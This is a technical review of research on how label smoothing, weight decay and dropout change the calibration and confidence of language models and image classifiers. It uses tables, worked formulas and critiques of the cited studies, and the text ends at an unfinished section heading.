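The main evidence on modern language models comes from *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, by Huang, Lu and Zeng. Having found that SFT made models overconfident, they fine-tuned three base models on three public instruction datasets, with ε = 0 and with ε = 0.1. ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed as follows:

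| SFT dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one point. ECE also fell in every combination on two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. However, the HellaSwag entries for Mistral and Gemma after training on Alpaca are identical in every digit, so at least one is probably a copying error.

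*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* repeats the experiment in other languages and, usefully, gives numbers for the base models too. These are the average errors on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages:

| | Base | OpenHermes SFT, without → with smoothing | Tulu 3 SFT, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 → 0.044 | 0.185 → 0.043 |
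| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 → 0.043 | 0.066 → 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 → 0.032 | 0.073 → 0.038 |

Smoothing brought the error back roughly to the base model's level, even in languages that the fine-tuning data did not cover. In Yoruba, for example, ordinary SFT made the models more confident but no more accurate, and smoothing visibly reduced the excess confidence.

The benefit was smaller on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Smoothing reduced Llama's calibration error after OpenHermes SFT only from 0.159 to 0.153. Mistral was an exception to the usual pattern of SFT worsening calibration. Its base model was already poorly calibrated on this test (0.150), and ordinary SFT reduced the error to 0.132 and 0.129. Smoothing reduced it a little further, to 0.113 and 0.107.

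The formula for the optimum does not explain these gains. In the multilingual study, the researchers rescaled the model's scores for the answer options to sum to 1. Suppose the options are single letters, and the true probabilities are 0.9 for one letter and 0.033 for each of the other three. At the smoothed optimum these fall to 0.81 and 0.03, because the reserved 10% goes to tokens that the test ignores, and rescaling returns them to 0.9 and 0.033.

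Smoothing must therefore affect the answer options in another way. Huang, Lu and Zeng show that the smoothing penalty tracks the average distance between the largest logit and all the others, to within ln $K$. The simplest way for a network to reduce that distance is to shrink its logits in general, which would also make it less confident on questions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. This explanation is an inference, but the entropies in the multilingual study fit it. On GlobalMMLU, Gemma's average entropy over the options was 1.79 before SFT, 0.95 after SFT on OpenHermes and 1.67 after smoothed SFT. The units appear to be bits, which would make the maximum for four options 2.

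In a further explanation, Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that smoothing keeps a network's internal features more diverse. Fine-tuning can make these features less diverse, and a published bound connects lower diversity with worse calibration on unfamiliar data. This could also be true, but it takes more steps than the explanation that smoothing generally shrinks the logits, and it relies on a bound that limits the error without giving its actual size.

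Memory use may be one reason smoothing remains rare in SFT. Fast routines for ordinary cross-entropy avoid storing the logit of every vocabulary token, but often do not support smoothing. With Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a plain implementation of the smoothed loss used 28 GB of memory for a batch of 8,192 tokens. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote a routine that needs 1.2 GB.

### Small models with large vocabularies

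When Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 3 model on the same data, label smoothing clearly improved the model with 8 billion parameters, helped the 3-billion model much less, and helped the 1-billion model least.

They attribute this to a limit on how confident a small model can be. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector of length $D$ by a matrix of weights. If the weights and the hidden values are bounded, the logits are too, and the largest possible gap between one token's logit and the rest is about $\rho\sqrt{D}$, where ρ reflects the size of those bounds. The highest probability the model can give to any token is then about

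$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

With a vocabulary of $K$ = 128,000 and an invented value of 0.25 for ρ, the limit is 98.6% when $D$ = 4,096, the length used in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It is only 39% when $D$ = 2,048, as in the 1-billion-parameter model, though a smaller vocabulary of 32,000 would raise that to 72%. Label smoothing penalizes confidence, so it doesn't help a model that is underconfident or cannot become overconfident.

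Gemma-2B has the same hidden length as the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but a larger vocabulary, and smoothing changed it less, which supports the role of the vocabulary. Its successor, Gemma-2-2B, fits less well. It also has a short hidden vector and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet after ordinary SFT it was by far the most overconfident model in the MMLU results and gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute the difference to *softcapping*, a function in Gemma 2 that limits the size of the logits. But by their own bound, limiting the logits should make extreme confidence harder to reach.

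The bound also applies to the whole vocabulary. A gap of 11 between two logits is too small to give one token most of the probability across 128,000 tokens, but it is more than enough to give one of four answer letters 99.99% of the probability when rescaled over those letters. So a small model could satisfy the bound and still be extremely overconfident on a multiple-choice test. Small Llama models do show a weaker effect, but the cause remains uncertain.

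### Smoothing compared with rescaling

Developers can easily lower a model's average confidence without label smoothing. *Temperature scaling* divides all of a trained model's logits by a single number $T$, which the developer chooses using held-out data. A $T$ above 1 reduces confidence and a $T$ below 1 increases it, without changing the top answer.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on image classifiers. They trained the same network with several amounts of smoothing, then tested it on clean photographs and on photographs with five levels of blur, noise and other damage. Without temperature scaling, the smoothed networks had the lowest calibration error, but the best amount of smoothing depended on how badly the images were damaged. After temperature scaling on clean images,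 the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every level. They conclude that smoothing makes a model "artificially underconfident". This can offset the overconfidence that models tend to show on unfamiliar data.

The same reasoning could apply to fine-tuned language models, because MMLU questions differ from typical instruction data. It would explain why the same ε = 0.1 left Mistral with an error of 0.094 after fine-tuning on Alpaca but only 0.014 after OpenHermes. A single amount of smoothing cannot suit every degree of overconfidence. The MMLU results above compare smoothed and unsmoothed models without adjusting the temperature of either, so they do not show whether smoothing would beat ordinary SFT with a well-chosen temperature.

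Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found that smoothing can even get in the way of later rescaling. They trained networks on three image datasets and on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts to sort by topic. For each dataset they picked the value of ε that gave the lowest ECE on the test data, which favours smoothing. ECE, in per cent, was:

| | Ordinary training, before → after rescaling | Label smoothing, before → after rescaling |
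|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 |

Label smoothing produced better calibration than ordinary training in every comparison before temperature scaling and worse calibration in every comparison after it, though the difference after scaling was negligible on CIFAR-100. A more flexible recalibration method replaces the confidence scores in each range with the accuracy observed in that range. With this method, ordinary training was still better calibrated on all four datasets, but the gap was narrower on three and wider on CIFAR-100 (1.27 against 2.01). Not all regularizers follow this pattern, since a penalty on the size of the logits did better than ordinary training on 20 Newsgroups after temperature scaling.

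Wang and colleagues trace the problem to lost information. They measured how easy each example was by how early in training a network learned to classify it correctly. Ordinary training left the top logits spread over a wide range that partly reflected this difficulty, while smoothing compressed them into a narrow band in which easy and hard examples looked much the same. Temperature scaling can widen that band, but it cannot restore the lost distinctions. They also found that the best ε fell as more training data raised accuracy. One would expect this if smoothing lowers average confidence to match average accuracy without adjusting it for individual examples.

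Label smoothing is a crude but often effective way to correct a model's average confidence. It suits SFT better than pretraining, which leaves little overconfidence to remove. A developer with held-out questions can usually make the same correction after training by adjusting the model's temperature, and can measure how large the correction needs to be.

### Does doubt fall on the right answers?

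Ranking matters most in *selective classification*, where a system answers only if its confidence is high enough and refers all other questions to a person. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained image networks from scratch and varied only ε, the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the networks had to classify every image. As coverage (the share of images they answered) fell, the smoothed networks became worse than the ordinary ones, and more smoothing did more damage. When at most 1% of their answers could be wrong on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the smoothed networks' coverage was close to zero.

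They also mixed sketches of the same objects into the test, to represent data that the networks had learned less well. The error rates on the most confident 10% of this mixture, calculated from their counts, were:

| ε | ResNet-50 | ViT-S-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Label smoothing at the usual setting, ε = 0.1, nearly tripled the number of errors among ResNet-50's most confident answers. Most of the added errors were on sketches, so smoothing had made the network relatively more confident on unfamiliar images, where it was most often wrong.

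The gradients of the loss suggest why. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is $q_k - p_k$, and training lowers the logit when the slope is positive. Smoothing replaces $p_k$ with $(1-\varepsilon)p_k + \varepsilon/K$, which adds

$$\varepsilon\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

to the slope. For the top answer, $p_k$ is the probability that the answer is right. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down harder when the answer is likely to be right.

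Take two questions with four options each, and suppose that a partly trained model is 80% confident on both. Its answer is right 95% of the time on questions like the first and 40% of the time on questions like the second. With ε = 0.1:

| | Likely right (95%) | Likely wrong (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope without smoothing | −0.150 | +0.400 |
| Added by smoothing | +0.070 | +0.015 |
| Slope with smoothing | −0.080 | +0.415 |

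With label smoothing, training still moves both logits in the right direction, but smoothing nearly halves the rise in confidence in the good answer and hardly changes the fall in confidence in the bad one.

A model that went on to fit both questions perfectly would reach the optimum, where the ranking is intact. Real networks fit some inputs much better than others, and Xia and colleagues argue that the imbalance then persists. Their measurements support this. Among predictions to which the smoothed ResNet-50 gave the same probability, the wrong ones had higher top logits than the right ones, while the network trained without smoothing showed little difference. But the gradients explain the direction of the effect better than its size. In the example, the two slopes differ by 0.55 without smoothing and by 0.495 with it, so smoothing slows the separation of good answers from bad by only a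 tenth. For confident errors to triple, such small disadvantages must build up over a long training run.

### Repairing the ranking

Because the problem lies in the size of the top logit, *logit normalisation* can correct it. This method subtracts the average logit from every logit, divides the results by their $p$-norm, and uses the largest resulting value as the confidence score. The $p$-norm is $(\sum_k |z_k|^p)^{1/p}$, where $z_k$ are the logits after the subtraction and the developer chooses the exponent $p$ using held-out data.

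Consider two answers with these centred logits:

| | Logits | Softmax probability of top answer | Normalised score ($p$ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, −2, −2, −2 | 0.875 | 0.977 |
| B | 5, 3, −2.67, −2.67, −2.67 | 0.880 | 0.963 |

Softmax ranks answer B slightly above answer A. Logit normalisation ranks A higher because it lowers the score of an answer whose top logit is high relative to its probability. In a network trained with label smoothing, such answers are more often wrong, and Xia and colleagues found that normalisation recovered most of the lost performance. It did little for networks trained without smoothing, in which the top logit gave no such extra information about errors.

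The repaired score is useful for ranking answers, but it is not a probability. A score of 0.977 does not mean that the answer is right 97.7% of the time. Computing the score requires the logits, so a user who sees only the model's text cannot use it.

It is unclear how far the damage extends to language models. Xia and colleagues also found it in small networks trained on tables of customer data and in one trained to classify film reviews, which used a much larger ε of 0.6. The two studies of fine-tuned language models report accuracy and calibration error, neither of which measures discrimination. The damage could carry over, because the added slope takes almost the same form with a large vocabulary, where 1/$K$ is negligible. But SFT is short and starts from a model that has usually learned to rank its answers without smoothing, so the damage may have less time to build up. Computing AUROC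 from the same multiple-choice probabilities would test this with little extra work.

Label smoothing during supervised fine-tuning usually brings a language model's average confidence closer to its accuracy on multiple-choice tests. So far, there is no comparable evidence that it helps language models discriminate, which means giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In the networks where researchers have measured selective classification, smoothing made the ranking of answers by confidence worse.

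### Spoken hedges and abstention

A limited search found no experiment on whether label smoothing changes how often a language model hedges in words or declines to answer. The nearest work, *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), argues that training on targets of 1 and 0 makes language models overconfident and so more likely to hallucinate. It proposes contextually smoothed labels instead. After "The student did well in", such labels could split probability between "physics" and "maths" and give none to a semicolon. Uniform smoothing's main weakness is that it gives probability even to implausible tokens, so success with contextual labels would be little evidence that uniform smoothing reduces hallucination.

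The formula gives no reason to expect more hedging. Suppose 5% of the training answers to some type of question begin with "I'm not sure" and the rest make assertions. With a vocabulary of 128,000, smoothing multiplies the probability of both openings by 0.9 and adds almost nothing to either, so the ratio of hedges to assertions stays at 5 to 95. If none of the training answers hedge, the opening of a hedge gets only the 0.00000078 that smoothing adds to every token.

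Teaching a model to abstain normally means changing the words it learns to write. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) does this without correctness labels. The method measures a base model's confidence in its answer to each training question, then fine-tunes it to respond "I'm not sure" when confidence was low and to keep its own answer when confidence was high. Unlike label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over the whole vocabulary, this method moves all of it to a sentence expressing doubt when confidence is low.

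Softer probabilities alone may not make a model express more doubt in words. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found only a moderate correlation between the uncertainty models express and how much their answers to the same question vary in meaning. Smoothing could still affect abstention indirectly. Training a model to decline low-confidence questions depends on how its confidence ranks them, so if smoothing had damaged that ranking, the model would learn to decline more of the questions it could have answered and fewer of those it would get wrong.

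## What do weight decay and dropout do to a model's confidence?

Weight decay shrinks a model's weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. Unlike label smoothing, neither changes the targets the model learns from. Both can reduce overconfidence in classifiers that train on the same data many times. Language model pretraining is so different that much of what researchers learned from classifiers does not apply to it.

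### Why logits keep growing

Suppose a network has memorised its training set, so that its top answer is right on every training question. Its training accuracy cannot rise any further, but its loss can still fall. With two possible answers, let $w$ be the logit of the right answer relative to the wrong one. The model's confidence is $1/(1+e^{-w})$ and its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$:

| $w$ | Confidence | Loss |
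|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 |

The slope of the loss, $-1/(1+e^{w})$, approaches zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it, so gradient descent keeps raising $w$ for as long as training lasts. This growth doesn't reflect any new evidence. Even if the network is right on only 80% of new questions, it ends up assigning nearly 100% probability to its answers.

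Logits depend on many layers of weights, so modest growth in each layer has a large effect. In a simple ten-layer network without biases or normalisation, making every weight 10% larger multiplies the logits by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6.

Weight decay in its classical form adds a penalty on the squared weights. If $w$ is the only weight, this is the same as the earlier penalty on large logits, and training minimises

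$$\ln(1+e^{-w}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

As before, the gap between accuracy and confidence equals λ times the logit. Training accuracy is 100%, so $1 - \text{confidence} = \lambda w$, which has these solutions:

| λ | $w$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 |
| 0.001 | 5.24 | 0.995 |

Weight decay stops the growth at a point that depends only on its strength, λ. With λ = 0.1, the model is 84% confident whether its answer is right on 99% of new questions or on 60%. With λ fixed, adding more identical training examples does not raise confidence, because the loss is an average. If the loss were a sum, 100 identical examples would count 100 times as much against the same penalty as one example does. That would be equivalent to reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.001, and confidence would rise from 84% to 99.5%.

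### The evidence from image classifiers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used the growth of the logits to explain why image classifiers had become overconfident. They compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Late in the training of a 110-layer network, the loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so its probability estimates were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly.

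Developers had been reducing weight decay, and the best ImageNet models in 2015 used about a tenth as much as their predecessors. When Guo and colleagues varied weight decay in a 110-layer network, calibration kept improving as decay increased well past the value that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tuned weight decay for accuracy would therefore have set it too low for the best calibration.

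Joo and Chung found that stronger weight decay improved their classifier's test loss and calibration only up to λ = 0.001, ten times the usual value. Larger values reduced accuracy, and from λ = 0.003 all the weights collapsed to zero. No value they tried gave logits of the right size, because the logits were still much too large up to λ = 0.001 and were zero after the collapse. Because weight decay gave poor control over confidence, they penalized the logits directly instead.

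### Why this transfers poorly to language models

The logits grow without limit only when a network has fitted its training data almost perfectly. Pretraining usually passes over the data about once, so the model sees most of the text for the first time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares conventional language models with a billion parameters, trained on either 96 billion distinct tokens or one billion tokens repeated 96 times. With distinct tokens, weight decay brought no benefit, and removing it made training converge faster. With repeated tokens, removing it severely worsened both the validation loss and the benchmark results.

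D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, also studied training with nearly a single pass over the data. Unlike the diffusion study, they found that weight decay lowered the training loss, and they credited it with stabilizing training. They attributed these benefits to its effect on optimization and concluded that it is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". The two studies differ on how much decay helps in a single pass, but neither supports the classical view that decay works by preventing overfitting.

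Normalisation layers make the logits depend less on the size of the weights. A common type divides a vector by the root mean square of its values, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). If weight decay halves the weights that produce such a vector, the normalisation layer's output stays the same. Decay can still shrink the logits through the weights after the last division, which are the output matrix and the final normalisation layer's learned multipliers (*gains*). But it can't shrink them through every layer at once, as it does in the simple ten-layer network.

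The optimizer matters too. Developers usually pretrain language models with AdamW, which updates each weight θ as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \gamma\lambda\,\theta_t$$

Here γ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay term is separate from the gradient, which is why it is called *decoupled*. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size but not the decay, so the two no longer balance at the point given by the penalty formula.

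In the one-weight example, the gradient always has the same sign and changes slowly, so the fraction is close to 1 however small the gradient becomes. The weight stops growing when $\lambda w = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight stops at $w = 10$ and the confidence is 99.995%, compared with 84% under the classical penalty with the same $\lambda$.

Gradients in real training are noisy, which leads to a different balance. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, by Nakatsuka and Kubo, uses a model in which noise dominates the updates. Decay then brings the typical size of a weight to about $\sqrt{\gamma/2\lambda}$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 this is about 0.044, and for a long stretch of training the typical weight in its layers' matrices was between 0.80 and 0.98 times that size. The formula doesn't depend on the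 data, so a higher $\lambda$ mostly changes the scale of the weights. After normalisation, much of that change has no effect on the model's output, although it changes how large each update is relative to the weights.

### Pretraining with more decay than usual

The most thorough experiments on language models are in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, by Han, Bordt, Zhang and Kakade. They compared 38 models that differed in size, design, length of training and weight decay, then fine-tuned most of them on the same tasks. *Plasticity* here means how well a pretrained model performs on a new task after further training on it. The best of the decay values they tried were:

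| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the best pretraining loss only in the longest runs and never gave the best results after fine-tuning. The entry for the 4B model is coarse because the comparison covered only 0, 0.1 and 1.0. In the long OLMo runs, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model performed noticeably better after fine-tuning.

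In one fine-tuning task, on safety, Han and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 examples of safe responses, then gave them 100 harmful requests. A separate model scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4. They report that higher weight decay in pretraining helped on this task and on the eleven reasoning and language understanding tasks.

But measurements of plasticity can be misleading. Nakatsuka and Kubo replaced the embedding table of OLMo 2 and measured how well the model relearned it from a fixed amount of training. Checkpoints from later in pretraining seemed to learn more slowly. However, OLMo 2's recipe exempts this table from weight decay, so its values had grown from 0.020 at the start to 0.153 after 300,000 steps. The same learning rate therefore produced much smaller steps relative to the table's values. When they scaled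 the learning rate to the table and built the new table from shuffled rows of the old one, the later checkpoints learned slightly better than the early one, so most of the apparent loss of plasticity came from the table's scale and statistics.

A similar objection applies to Han and colleagues' main results, because they fine-tuned models with different decay at the same learning rate. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 makes the weights about 3.2 times smaller, according to the formula for the balance, so each update is larger relative to the weights. But they also fine-tuned one group of models again with learning rates that differed by a factor of six, and higher decay still gave better results when each model used its best settings. Step size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage.

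Greater plasticity could affect a model's confidence and hedging only indirectly. A model that adapts more readily should pick up more of whatever the fine-tuning data contain. If the examples hedge where the model is likely to be wrong, it should learn that pattern more fully, whereas uniformly assertive examples should make it more assertive. The experiments measured accuracy, solution quality and harmfulness, but not calibration.

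Another of their results bears more directly on calibration. In the shorter OLMo runs, the gap between loss on new text and loss on training text shrank steadily as weight decay increased. The models had therefore overfitted slightly even in a single pass over the data, and decay reduced the overfitting. Since overfitting is one cause of overconfidence, models trained with more decay might be slightly better calibrated. But the base models in earlier tests were already well calibrated, so there is little room for improvement.

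Weight decay is also a poor explanation for differences between current models, since nearly all published pretraining recipes use 0.1. It cannot by itself explain why a base model and the assistant built on it often differ greatly in calibration, because both have the same pretraining decay. That decay might still affect how strongly later training changes the model.

### Confidence neurons

Some networks contain neurons, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons, that mainly adjust how confident the output is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. Each layer of a model adds to a vector of hidden values. In GPT-2, the final *LayerNorm*, a normalisation layer, subtracts the average of these values and divides by their standard deviation, and the output matrix then turns the result into logits. In GPT-2 Small, the vector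 has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions within it have almost no effect on the logits. The entropy neurons add their output almost entirely in those directions.

Such an output hardly changes any logit directly, but it increases the standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides everything else by a larger number. If a neuron's output doubles the standard deviation, every logit is halved. With the logits of 4, 2 and 0 from the Canberra example, confidence would fall from 86.7% to 66.5%. This is temperature scaling with $T$ = 2, except that the temperature varies from token to token.

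Confidence neurons have unusually large weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each update, so a weight can stay unusually large only if the gradients keep enlarging it, which they would not do consistently unless the weight helped to lower the loss. Yet these neurons barely affect the logits directly, so Stolfo and colleagues inferred that they must matter in some other way. Noise in the gradients can also keep weights away from zero, but it should leave a layer's neurons with weights of similar size and would not explain a few outliers.

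Stolfo and colleagues then tested this inference by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring how much the loss changed, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six confidence neurons, it made the change in loss much smaller, so most of their effect had come through LayerNorm. They found confidence neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

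In GPT-2 Small, one of the strongest of these neurons slightly increased the loss when the model's top prediction was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. The researchers call this hedging. The neuron was especially active in repeated text, where a model can usually copy the next token from the first occurrence. When the researchers held the neuron's activation at its average from before the repetition, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. This hedging is a change in token probabilities, and the experiments do not show that the neuron makes a model write "probably" more often.

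Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, provide a further test. They gradually replaced every LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a fixed scaling while fine-tuning the model. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling the top three confidence neurons then no longer changed the loss, as the explanation predicts. The model had also become more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

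The loss of the confidence neurons may not explain the whole change, because the model without LayerNorm was compared with the original model, which had not undergone the extra fine-tuning. In a control model that kept its LayerNorm, fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons' effect. Baroni and colleagues also suspect that the other layers received more variable inputs and became worse at representing uncertainty.

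The mechanism is another reason why shrinking the weights doesn't necessarily make a language model less confident. If decay made the output matrix smaller, training could compensate by reducing the output of the confidence neurons. LayerNorm would then divide by a smaller number, and the logits could return to the size that gives the lowest loss. Since pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the model should be close to calibrated at that size.

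### What dropout does during training

At each training step, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$. The usual version multiplies the remaining outputs by $1/(1-p)$ to keep each unit's average output the same. Developers normally turn dropout off after training.

Suppose two answers each have a logit of 4 relative to the only alternative. Two units support one of them, contributing 2 each, and 100 units support the other, contributing 0.04 each. With $p$ = 0.5, the results are:

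| | Two units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with dropout off | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Average confidence with dropout on | 86.6% | 98.1% |
| Average loss with dropout on, if the answer is right | 0.182 | 0.020 |

For the answer that depends on two units, dropout removes both in a quarter of cases, and the confidence falls to 50%. Random removals hardly affect the sum of 100 small contributions. The loss is therefore about nine times higher for the two-unit answer, so training with dropout favours networks that spread their support across many units. Dropout discourages confidence that rests on a few units, but a network can still be very confident in other ways. Unlike label smoothing, dropout therefore has no simple formula for how much it lowers a model's confidence.

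### The Bayesian reading

In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over possible weights, given the data, instead of one fixed set (summarised in Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control*). On this view, each random choice of which units to remove is a draw from an approximation to that distribution. The data firmly support an answer if many draws produce it, but the model is uncertain if the draws disagree.

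To use this, a developer has to leave dropout on after training, run the same input many times with different units removed, and average the resulting probabilities, a method called *Monte Carlo dropout*. In the example, it would give 86.6% for the first answer and 98.1% for the second. Ordinary use, with dropout off and a single run, gives 98.2% for both, which loses the information about uncertainty. Twenty runs take about twenty times as much computation as one, which is a serious drawback for a large language model.

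The network also needs to have been trained with dropout. Lin and colleagues found that turning dropout on only at test time gave worse task performance than not using it. They suggest that removing units at random can break structure the network learned in training.

### Dropout in pretraining and fine-tuning

Dropout was first used at a high rate, $p$ = 0.5, which had fallen to 0.1 by the time of BERT and GPT-2. Large models then mostly abandoned it. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether this was a good decision. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which predict the next token. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and in some runs they applied dropout for only the first 35% of training.

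The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. Without dropout, the Pythia models also did better on grammar, and BERT did better on question answering and slightly better on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only at the start of training was also worse than not using it. The researchers did not measure calibration, but the loss was cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, so the models with dropout gave worse probabilities overall. Any improvement in calibration was therefore smaller than the harm dropout did to the predictions in other respects.

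Liu and colleagues also found that one method of editing facts worked better on BERT models pretrained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit would have to change all of them. This would make sense, since dropout favours predictions supported by many units.

Fine-tuning is a more promising setting for dropout, since it often repeats a small dataset several times. Lin and colleagues applied it to *LoRA*, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only two small matrices, whose product it adds to them. Their version removes random rows and columns from both matrices. They fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-base, a 184-million-parameter text model, on three classification tasks, using LoRA and a variant called AdaLoRA. The ECE, in per cent, changed as follows:

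| Method, without → with dropout | Sentiment (SST-2) | Entailment (RTE) | Paraphrase (MRPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.61 → 3.07 | 14.45 → 9.88 | 11.00 → 8.56 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.09 → 2.59 | 12.12 → 11.15 | 8.62 → 5.07 |

Higher accuracy may explain part of this, as it may have for GRPO. On the entailment task, LoRA's accuracy rose by 2.9 points while its error fell by 4.6. AdaLoRA's result on the paraphrase task is harder to explain this way, because its error fell by 3.6 points but its accuracy rose by only 0.5.

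Lin and colleagues also left dropout on during testing and averaged over several random removals, so the table shows the combined effect of training with dropout and averaging afterwards. They compared the two parts separately for task performance but not for calibration, so the reduction in ECE may depend on the averaging. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, dropout raised its MMLU accuracy from 40.6% to 42.5%, but they measured calibration only on the smaller classifier.

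### Using dropout to imitate ignorance

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) uses dropout for a different purpose. One way to estimate a model's confidence is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal values to predict whether its answer is right. Training a probe requires examples of the model being wrong. If the only available questions are so easy that the model nearly always gets them right, the probe learns to predict success every time.

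They solve this by applying dropout to the model's attention layers while it answers easy questions. The weakened model makes mistakes, and the probe learns what the model's internal values look like during those mistakes. The researchers then use the probe on the original model, with dropout off. "Training time" in their paper refers to training the probe. The language model's weights and answers don't change, so this dropout is not a regularizer in the usual sense.

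They tested the method on two sets of hard questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and one easy set, ARC-Easy. For probes that read the model after it had answered, the ECE changed as follows:

| Model, ordinary probe → dropout probe | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.551 → 0.179 | 0.455 → 0.100 | 0.054 → 0.199 |
| Phi-4 | 0.399 → 0.237 | 0.261 → 0.086 | 0.008 → 0.181 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.610 → 0.533 | 0.406 → 0.274 | 0.027 → 0.014 |

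The dropout probes were better calibrated on hard questions, in some cases by a wide margin, but usually worse on easy ones, because their confidence had become too low. For probes that read the model before it answered, the Brier score on hard questions improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC rose in six and fell in six, so the probes had not become reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

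Most of the benefit seems to come from lowering the average confidence. Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.7% of the GPQA questions correctly. A forecaster who assigned a 24.7% chance to every answer would get a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.227 for the better of the two dropout probes. Across all 12 comparisons, the dropout probe beat a constant forecast set to the model's accuracy in only two. But a constant forecast requires knowing the model's accuracy on hard questions in advance, and Hager and colleagues designed their method for cases where that accuracy is unknown.

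### Can dropout explain how sure current models are?

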